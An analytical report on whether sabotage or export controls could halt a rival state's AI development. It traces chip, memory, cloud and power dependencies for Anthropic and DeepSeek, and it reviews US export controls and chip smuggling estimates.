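# Sabotaging a rival's AI development: how distributed supply chains limit it, and what an attempt would risk

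## What a kill switch over a rival's AI development would have to do

A state might try to slow or stop a rival state's work on artificial intelligence (AI) through sabotage, such as a cyberattack, a cut in supplies or a bombing. Some strategists argue that sabotage could halt a rival's AI development altogether. That would depend on how developers make AI and how many separate organisations are involved.

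Developers train modern AI systems by passing very large amounts of data through a neural network, a program with billions of numbers that the training software adjusts until the network does its task well. At the largest companies, a training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a file of these numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can then run the model to answer questions, write software or plan work, which is called inference. Compute is the processing capacity that training and inference use.

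A kill switch lets one actor halt a whole system at once and keep it halted. Over a rival's AI, it would amount to comprehensive sabotage, which stops the rival's AI development as a whole and not merely one site, company or training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the similar term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery with which countries could jointly halt dangerous AI work if they chose to. Countries that build an Off Switch agree to it and accept monitoring, whereas a rival subjected to a kill switch has not consented and will spend money and talent on getting around it.

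A state would want a kill switch over a rival's AI development because it fears falling behind for good. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, reason that AI progress could give one country a decisive military advantage, and that other countries might interfere before that happened. If capable systems also speed up the design of their successors, a lead of a few months could widen. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The same worry motivates the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another by threatening sabotage. These arguments are about hypothetical scenarios, and Barnett and Scher call the thinking about a world of mutual sabotage nascent.

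### What AI development needs

Chip design comes first. Large American companies, led by Nvidia, design most AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), and they rely on specialist design software from a few vendors. The chips do thousands of calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications used throughout training and inference.

Making the chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. ASML reports that it sold 300 new machines of all types in 2025 and ended the year with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than a year's sales. The machines go into fabrication plants, or fabs. The Taiwanese company TSMC has the great majority of the most advanced fab capacity, according to estimates in *AI Chip Components* by Epoch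 AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

To become an AI chip, a processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use much of the rest of the logic, so some of it could be diverted to AI chips in a shortage. Memory has no such reserve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that the three main memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

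The chips then go into data centres, which need cooling, fast networks and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly what 1.5 million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A new generator in the United States typically waits about five years to be connected to the grid, according to the economist Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

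Many developers rent most of their chips from cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Five large cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. A provider can therefore stop a developer by closing its account, even in a country with plenty of chips, at least until the developer finds another provider.

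Companies train the largest models, but universities, national laboratories and independent institutes also develop models, datasets and methods, often with companies as partners. Other researchers and firms adapt models with open weights, which the makers publish for anyone to download. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies 4,520 organisations with a recurring role in public documents since November 2022. It describes them as a network rather than a chain, since one firm may be another's supplier, customer and competitor at the same time. The search started from 36 model providers and used mostly English-language sources, so it probably missed many suppliers only distantly connected to those firms, particularly Chinese ones.

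*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data and algorithms as the remaining technical inputs, with skilled people necessary at every stage.

The supply chain has thousands of participants, and losing any one of them would matter roughly little in some layers but a great deal in others. Akimitsu compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A market with four equal firms scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, though this is a rough figure based on traffic on a single platform. Cloud services score 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and the most advanced lithography 10,000.

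A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that losing one would hold up every later stage. Akimitsu argues that the danger at a chokepoint is more that an input becomes unavailable than that its price rises. If an input makes up 1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds only 1% to the cost of the chip, but a manufacturer that cannot get the input at all cannot make the chip.

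A chokepoint in the AI supply chain does not by itself give one country a kill switch over a rival's AI development. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) credits the United States with particular strength in chip design, design software, chipmaking equipment and cloud services, and China with large capacity in older types of chip, assembly and electronics. China also produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Several of the narrowest chokepoints are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Sabotaging one of these would cut off supplies to the rival, but also to third countries and quite possibly to the attacker's own AI companies.

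### What an attacker can destroy, withhold or never fully erase

An attacker can destroy fabs, lithography machines, data centres, power supplies and the chips already in place, but the owner can replace them over months or years, depending on the item.

An attacker can disrupt other inputs only by withholding them, which requires controlling them or persuading those who do. These inputs include licences for design software, maintenance, cloud accounts and future deliveries of chips. Withholding them slows the rival's growth first, because the rival keeps what it has already bought. A later export ban would not take back chips already sold. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip commonly used as a yardstick), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

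Data, algorithms and weights are harder to take away from a rival than chips because they can be copied. Sastry and colleagues point out that two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it. A published paper or dataset, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. They note that the United States government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A company can keep its weights secret, but secrecy protects against theft. A saboteur wants the owner to lose the file, and the owner can store spare copies wherever it likes. Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model, perhaps a few dozen compared with tens of thousands, according to Sastry and colleagues.

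What the engineers know fits none of these headings neatly. It survives the loss of any building they worked in.

### One training run, one company, one country

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which a run can resume. Interrupting a run therefore sets the developer back by the work done since the last checkpoint plus the time it takes to restart the machines. A company's research also extends beyond its largest run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs.

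To stop a company's AI development, an attacker would have to disable all its sites and cut off both the computing capacity it rents and any it could rent at short notice. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller model makers, recommendation systems, image generators, biology and other uses. Even if an attack stopped a country's leading developer, the government could move some of this capacity, and the developer's staff, to a competitor.

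To stop a country's AI development, an attacker would have to stop every company with enough compute, the cloud providers with spare capacity, the universities, the use of chips that its firms rent abroad, and the use of weights that people have already downloaded, all at the same time. Akimitsu's figures suggest how widely the work is spread among developers. Measured by developer, the concentration index for 2025 was around 490, the score that about twenty equal developers would produce. Measured by country, it was above 5,000 by 2026. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in his 2025 sample, and American organisations released 68. Almost all of the activity is therefore in two countries, but an attacker would have to stop many developers in either one.

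### Delay and denial

One successful attack can delay a rival from reaching an AI capability. Denial, which means keeping the rival from reaching it at all, requires the attacker to keep striking, or keep withholding what the rival needs, for as long as the rival has the will, people and money to rebuild. This gets harder over time, because better algorithms and chips let developers reach a given level of capability with less hardware. Sastry and colleagues count this among the limits of any policy that works through compute.

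An attacker may only want to delay its rival. Half a year could be enough to catch up or to open negotiations. The delay is worth much less if both sides depend on the same supplier and the attacker's own programme loses the same half year. If the attacker fears that the rival will gain a lasting military advantage, a delay only postpones that advantage unless the attacker makes use of the time.

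### Reach, duration and response

A claim about sabotage can be checked by asking about its reach (the share of the system that stopped), its duration (the time until the system's function returned), and the response (what the target and other states did about it). Function may return well before anyone has repaired the damage if other equipment takes over.

A hypothetical attack that stopped 60% of a country's AI chips for three months would have a wide reach but a short duration, so the country would lose 15% of one year's computing (60% of a quarter). Growth would shrink the loss further. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a country growing at that pace would have had 40% of its present stock about ten months earlier (3 to the power of −10/12 is 0.4). For those three months, the country would therefore be working with the capacity it had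 about ten months before.

Losing 60% of its chips could slow a country's AI development by much more or much less than 60%. Suppose the country had used 40% of its chips for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If the surviving 40% are of a suitable kind and well enough connected, the government can put them all on research and training. Development would then lose almost nothing, but the country would go three months without chatbots and recommendation feeds. If the attack happened to hit the research clusters, and the country was slow to reassign its other chips, development could stop almost completely for a while. The split in this example is plausible, since OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025 and about half for inference, according to Epoch AI.

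Whether the attacker ends up better off depends on how the rival country responds. The country might quietly repair its chips and spread them over more sites. It might strike the attacker's data centres in return, or treat the attack as an act of war. Its allies might cut off the attacker's supplies. A three-month delay would not be worth a war, but it might be worthwhile if talks on limiting AI followed.

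An attacker could try to achieve such a result in four ways. The first is to withhold supplies, as the United States does with its export controls on chips for China. Governments can do this openly and in peacetime, but the effect builds slowly. The second is to disable equipment remotely. This would reach chips the rival already has, but only if someone outside the country had kept a way to control them that the rival had not found and removed.

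The other two routes do damage directly. An attacker could cause a common-mode failure by spreading a fault through something that many separate systems share. Its reach would depend on how much the rival's systems have in common. The attacker could instead launch a kinetic attack, destroying sites with missiles, drones or explosives. Destruction lasts longer than most faults, but the attacker has to hit each site separately and can seldom hide what it has done from a government deciding how to respond.

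## Two AI developers traced through their suppliers: Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic and DeepSeek both train large language models but get their computing in very different ways. Anthropic, in San Francisco, keeps the weights of its Claude models private, while DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China, releases its models with open weights. Anthropic's suppliers are fairly easy to trace because it published a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned share sale, and American law requires a prospectus to set out the company's risks. DeepSeek has published nothing comparable, so most of what outsiders know about its hardware comes from its technical papers, its code and press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

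### Four families of chip and one main manufacturer

Anthropic lists four families of AI chip in its prospectus: Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips, and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. All four designers are American. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company, and the two will work together until at least 2031, according to heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*.

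Anthropic can move work between these chips using software that decides which chips, in which company's cloud, should do each job (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The company spent years building this software, which reduces its dependence on any one supplier. The chips are still imperfect substitutes. Moving a half-finished training run to a different kind of chip is much harder than sending a customer's question to one, because engineers tune training software closely to the hardware.

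The agreements named in the prospectus total $782 billion to $807 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, mostly for capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver. Just over half of the money is for TPUs, a little under a third for Nvidia's GPUs, about 14% for Amazon's cloud and less than 3% for AMD's chips. If Anthropic lost Nvidia or Amazon as a supplier, it would keep most of what it has ordered.

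Losing TSMC would be far worse, because TSMC makes the processors in all four families. Anthropic is less confident about its supply than Forkast, a trade publication that describes the company's mix of suppliers as designed so that no single geopolitical or supply-chain failure can halt its inference. Anthropic tells investors that a conflict, blockade or natural disaster affecting Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business*. It adds that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, and that efforts to build enough capacity outside Taiwan "remain in early stages". These warnings are not forecasts, because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but they are consistent with what is known about the industry.

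Samsung is one of the few companies that could make such chips instead, and Anthropic has discussed a custom chip with it, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. A new chip usually takes two or three years to go from design to volume production, so switching to Samsung would be little help in a sudden crisis.

SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company with several plants in Asia, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in American AI chips. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, notes that Anthropic describes much of its capacity as dependent on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia. Those suppliers buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML. Anthropic therefore has very little choice of suppliers further up the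 chain, even though using four families of chip gives it a choice of designer.

### Anthropic's clouds and data centres

Many more companies rent chips to Anthropic than manufacture them. Its three main cloud providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic is concerned these providers might put their own need for compute first. Anthropic also rents from Elon Musk's SpaceX and from "neoclouds", younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as Lambda, Fluidstack and Nscale.

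One of the largest projects is Project Rainier, which Amazon spread over multiple data centres in the United States. It entered full service in late 2025 with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, less than a year after Amazon announced it, according to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips and announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of further capacity. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and the agreement included more inference in Asia and Europe.

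The same month, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, the vast majority of it in the United States. Broadcom said it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts of this, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

Other agreements are much smaller. Anthropic can use a 300-megawatt SpaceX site in Tennessee, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly agreed to rent 460 megawatts from Nscale, a British company, for six years (Kobie, 2026, *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*). Forkast lists another 133 megawatts in Norway.

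Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will pay for and own a set of new American data centres that Anthropic will rent, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. A state that bombed one would be attacking the United States and destroying an investment by the government of Singapore.

In all, Anthropic was due to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. A 300-megawatt site would be less than a tenth of the 2026 total. Anthropic wanted larger sites, but it will now consider data centres as small as 50 megawatts because it can get power for them sooner. It seems to have spread out because electricity was scarce, rather than to survive an attack, but the spread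 would still limit an attack's reach.

Although Anthropic uses many sites, it warns that the others might not easily take over the work if a major data centre became unavailable, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險 從台積電供應到AI威脅人類生存*. Tom's Hardware reports that customers have consistently wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply. Losing a tenth of its capacity would therefore reduce its work by a tenth until it replaced that capacity.

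Anthropic could choose which work to give up, but it has less room to do so than the imaginary country in the earlier example, which used 40% of its chips for research and training. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic lost half of its compute and put the rest into this work, the work would get 50 out of every 100 units of compute Anthropic had before, down from 66, a fall of about a quarter. That would leave no compute for paying customers, who help fund the research.

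Replacing a data centre requires builders and electricity as well as chips. The Indian Express reports that TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete with a football stadium for electricians. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for electricians from other areas, who cost more. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic has also bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators. After an attack on many sites at once, the owners would all need the same workers and equipment.

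### DeepSeek's move from Nvidia to Huawei

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections between chips to comply with the American export rules of the time. DeepSeek then developed V3 into R1, the model that made the company famous in early 2025.

Moving to Chinese chips has been slow. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, had failed to complete a successful run, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Ascend chips were better suited to inference. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful at supporting inference but still struggling with training.

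The same month, a team led by Huawei claimed a partial success. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports the team's claim that it used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Post-training is a later and usually much shorter stage that improves how a model reasons and follows instructions. Post-training a model on Ascend chips is weaker evidence of their capability than a full training run would be, and the claim came from the Shenzhen city government, which has an interest in Huawei's success.

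DeepSeek's next model, V5, would be a fuller test. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies them as the new Ascend 950 generation. According to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model to start its training on Ascend hardware.

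Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre. That would be nearly 80 times as many chips as it used for V3. The Turkish newspaper places the data centre in Mongolia, which may be a mistake for the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. The figure is second-hand, and DeepSeek would still have to buy the chips and complete a training run on them.

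Changing chips also means rewriting software. Most AI developers have built their programs around CUDA, Nvidia's tools for writing and testing code for its chips. Huawei engineers now work in DeepSeek's offices and take its suggestions on how future chips should calculate and exchange data, according to a report by The Information, summarised in Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026). In September 2026, DeepSeek released several of its programming tools in versions for Huawei's Ascend chips. Exame cautions that DeepSeek tested the performance of one of these tools on an experimental, hand-tuned system, and that tests of components do not show how well the chips would train a complete model.

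DeepSeek has since released the software it uses to run its models for the public, with versions for both Nvidia and Ascend chips. According to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, DeepSeek says Ascend chips already handle large-scale traffic for its V4.1-Flash model. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the performance figures are DeepSeek's own, but other engineers can at least inspect the code.

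In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the partnership as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work, and DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or possibly 2027.

A chip designed in China can still depend on foreign suppliers. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, reported in 2025 that it had found TSMC silicon and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's newer processors with older ASML machines, because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell its most advanced ones to China. The Ascend 950DT, the version intended for training, carries 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that Huawei developed itself. Outsiders know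 much less about which factories make this memory and how much they can produce.

DeepSeek does not publish how many chips it owns, how many it rents, who supplies its cloud services or where all its data centres are. An attacker could learn some of this through spying, but would struggle to estimate the reach of an attack in advance or DeepSeek's losses afterwards.

### The layers compared

The table compares the layers for both companies. The times in the last column are approximate and assume that the builder has money, permits and access to equipment. TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona is a useful benchmark for fabrication. TSMC announced it in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. ASML took about two decades to develop the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

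| Layer | Main suppliers | Countries | Real alternatives | Usual time to build a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, which sells to the chipmakers behind both developers | Netherlands | None for the finest patterns; Nikon and Canon for coarser ones | 10 to 20 years for a new supplier |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Anthropic: TSMC. DeepSeek: TSMC for Nvidia chips, SMIC for Huawei chips | Taiwan, China | Two, Samsung and Intel, both with far less advanced capacity for AI chips | 3 to 5 years for a plant |
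| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; also Huawei's own memory for DeepSeek | South Korea, United States, China | Two if one of the three large makers fails, but with little to spare | 2 to 4 years for a plant |
| Chip design | Anthropic: Google with Broadcom, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD. DeepSeek: Nvidia, Huawei | United States, China | Three for Anthropic, one for DeepSeek | 2 to 3 years for a new chip; months or longer to adapt software |
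| Cloud services | Anthropic: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and neoclouds. DeepSeek: mostly undisclosed | United States, United Kingdom, China | Dozens | Weeks or months if another provider has free chips |
| Data centres and power | Dozens of owners, builders and utilities | Mostly the United States for Anthropic, with some sites in Europe and Asia; China for DeepSeek | Dozens | 1 to 3 years; longer where the grid is full |
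| Staff and methods | Universities, companies and shared software projects | Worldwide | Thousands of organisations | Months to hire; published methods need no rebuilding |

The layers with the fewest alternatives also take the longest to replace, which is the best evidence for the view that a few chokepoints could serve as a kill switch. The memory shortage tightens one of these chokepoints. If one of the three memory makers were lost, the other two could not make up for it because they have already sold their output.

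The lower layers also depend on the upper ones. An owner might rebuild a data centre in a year and then wait much longer for chips. The short replacement times in the lower half of the table therefore apply only when one or two sites are lost. If an attacker destroyed a large share of a country's AI chips, the time to recover would depend on how fast TSMC, SMIC and the memory makers could supply replacements, and on which other customers were willing to wait.

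### Staff, papers and shared code

Destroying buildings would disrupt AI research less than any other layer of the supply chain. Nearly every leading language model uses the transformer, a network design that eight researchers then working at Google published in 2017. All eight later left Google, and several founded AI companies. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. These researchers took what they had learned to new employers, while their former employers continued their own work.

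DeepSeek's work has spread through publication as well. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, based the architecture of its 2025 model Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design for V3. The Huawei-led team could post-train DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had released the weights. If DeepSeek closed, other companies could continue developing its models without needing permission.

Universities contribute methods, software and newly trained researchers. TileLang, a programming language for writing fast code for AI chips, began at Peking University. DeepSeek adopted it, and since September 2026 it has supported the Ascend 950 as well as chips from Nvidia and other manufacturers, according to Exame. A student who learns to use it can work for any of these companies. An analyst quoted by Global Times says that, because of DeepSeek's inference software, small teams that want to use Chinese chips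 no longer have to start from scratch.

Anthropic publishes less about how it trains its models, so more of its knowledge is in private code and in its staff's heads. It can back up the code elsewhere, and its staff can work from other offices. Staff can also move to other companies, and Anthropic has benefited from such moves. It hired a former executive of Stack Infrastructure, a large American data-centre developer, to lead its data-centre leasing, and its team includes two former Google executives, according to 董 in *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*.

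The researchers would still lose experiments in progress in an attack, and probably some unwritten knowledge about how particular machines behave. A team that scattered to several employers might take months to work well together again. More importantly, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, calls finding enough computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", The Indian Express reported. After a large loss of chips, the researchers would know as much as before but would learn new things more slowly.

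### Does concentration make a kill switch easy?

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on TSMC, a few memory makers and ASML. This is the basis for the argument that stopping one of these companies would stop AI development.

However, a halt at TSMC, like an export ban, would leave developers with the chips they already have. If deliveries of new chips stopped at the end of 2026, Anthropic would still have its 3.5 gigawatts of computing and could keep training models and serving customers. By the end of 2027 it would have about 3.5 gigawatts, minus any chips that had failed, instead of the 7 it had planned. That would be a severe setback for a company already short of compute. But the shortfall would build up over a year, during which Anthropic's researchers would probably find ways to do more with the same chips. Governments would also have time to give the remaining chips to the developers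 they considered most important.

The effect on DeepSeek would depend on which chipmaker stopped production. If SMIC stopped making Ascend chips, DeepSeek might have to postpone V5 or find Nvidia chips for it, but it could keep running its existing models on the hardware it has. If TSMC stopped, DeepSeek would lose a source of new Nvidia chips that American export controls have already restricted, but Huawei could still fill DeepSeek's orders as long as SMIC and the memory suppliers could deliver.

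A halt at TSMC would therefore probably damage Anthropic's plans more than DeepSeek's. An American government trying to slow DeepSeek would have little reason to sabotage a factory on which Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all depend. The Chinese government has had a similar reason for restraint, because Chinese developers have also relied on chips made in Taiwan. That reason weakens as companies like DeepSeek move to Huawei, but it remains because Huawei's production is still limited and many other Chinese industries need Taiwanese chips. An attack on Taiwan could also start a war, which would do harm far greater than any gain in AI.

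Anthropic and DeepSeek depend more evenly on ASML. TSMC makes chips for Anthropic's suppliers with ASML's newest machines, and SMIC makes them for Huawei with older ones. If ASML stopped working, factories on both sides would keep the machines they have but would eventually have trouble expanding or getting spare parts. Sabotaging ASML would therefore leave both sides with their AI, and it would be an attack on the Netherlands and its allies.

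A government can avoid most of this damage to itself, and the need to destroy anything, by persuading or compelling a supplier to refuse the rival but keep serving other customers. However, this gives the rival a strong reason to develop its own suppliers.

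## US chip export controls on China: withholding supplies at the narrowest point

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China short of the chips and chipmaking machines that advanced AI requires by restricting exports rather than destroying anything. Exporters must apply for a licence, and American officials refuse applications for the best chips by default. The controls are the longest-running attempt to deny a rival the compute for AI, so they are the best evidence of what a state can achieve by withholding supplies.

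Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but American law applies to them. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over advanced AI chips made anywhere with American technology.

### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, to fall just within the limits. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and ended legal sales of the H800 to China. Chinese-owned companies abroad have also needed licences since November 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered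 Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States required licences for it too, in April 2025. Those chips had the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s, so buyers paid roughly $82,000 for the processing power of one H100. An actual H100 cost around $25,000, judging by the prices in Epoch's list of smuggling cases. The H20's fast memory made it better at inference than this comparison suggests, but for training, buyers paid more than three times the normal price.

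The American government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the United States offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for this chip and its equivalents. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers or delay American orders, and the chips must pass through an American testing laboratory. A 25% tariff on H200s entering the United States is in effect an export fee, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

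In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates the rule to 19 November. Chip suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the equivalent at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

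By late 2026, the United States was willing to consider selling China an older chip while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent the newest ones.

### Withholding chips and withholding machines

The controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release. Refusing to sell finished chips slows the growth of China's data centres within months. Withholding chipmaking machines has little effect at first, but it limits how fast China can replace the missing chips with its own.

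The United States could not withhold the machines alone, because ASML is a Dutch company and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. American officials had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments, which both adopted controls in 2023.

SMIC has only older lithography machines. It can print finer patterns than they were built for by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. These defects lower the yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% for Huawei's best AI chips, up from 20% a year earlier. China can raise its output by improving yields without getting more machines, though the gains shrink as yields approach 100%.

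In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added high-bandwidth memory to the US controls. The new rules aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Memory has since become the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

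### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese companies have worked around the controls from the start, first by buying early. They filled their data centres with Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips while each was still allowed, and Huawei stockpiled foreign memory in the same way. A stockpile helps for a limited time. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling each year, chips that make up 10% of the total one year will make up about 3% the next.

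Smuggling does not depend on such a period. A buyer typically sets up a shell company in a country where the sale is legal and sends the servers on to China, where reselling them is also legal. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with alleged diversions outside China and scaled them up to allow for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the quantity each probably sold. Combining the two gave a median estimate equal to the processing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

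The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 80% of it has come to light. Researchers at CNAS had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch's borrows part of the CNAS method.

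Two cases account for more than 80% of the chips in the diversion allegations that Epoch AI collected. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously". Trade figures give some independent support for large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

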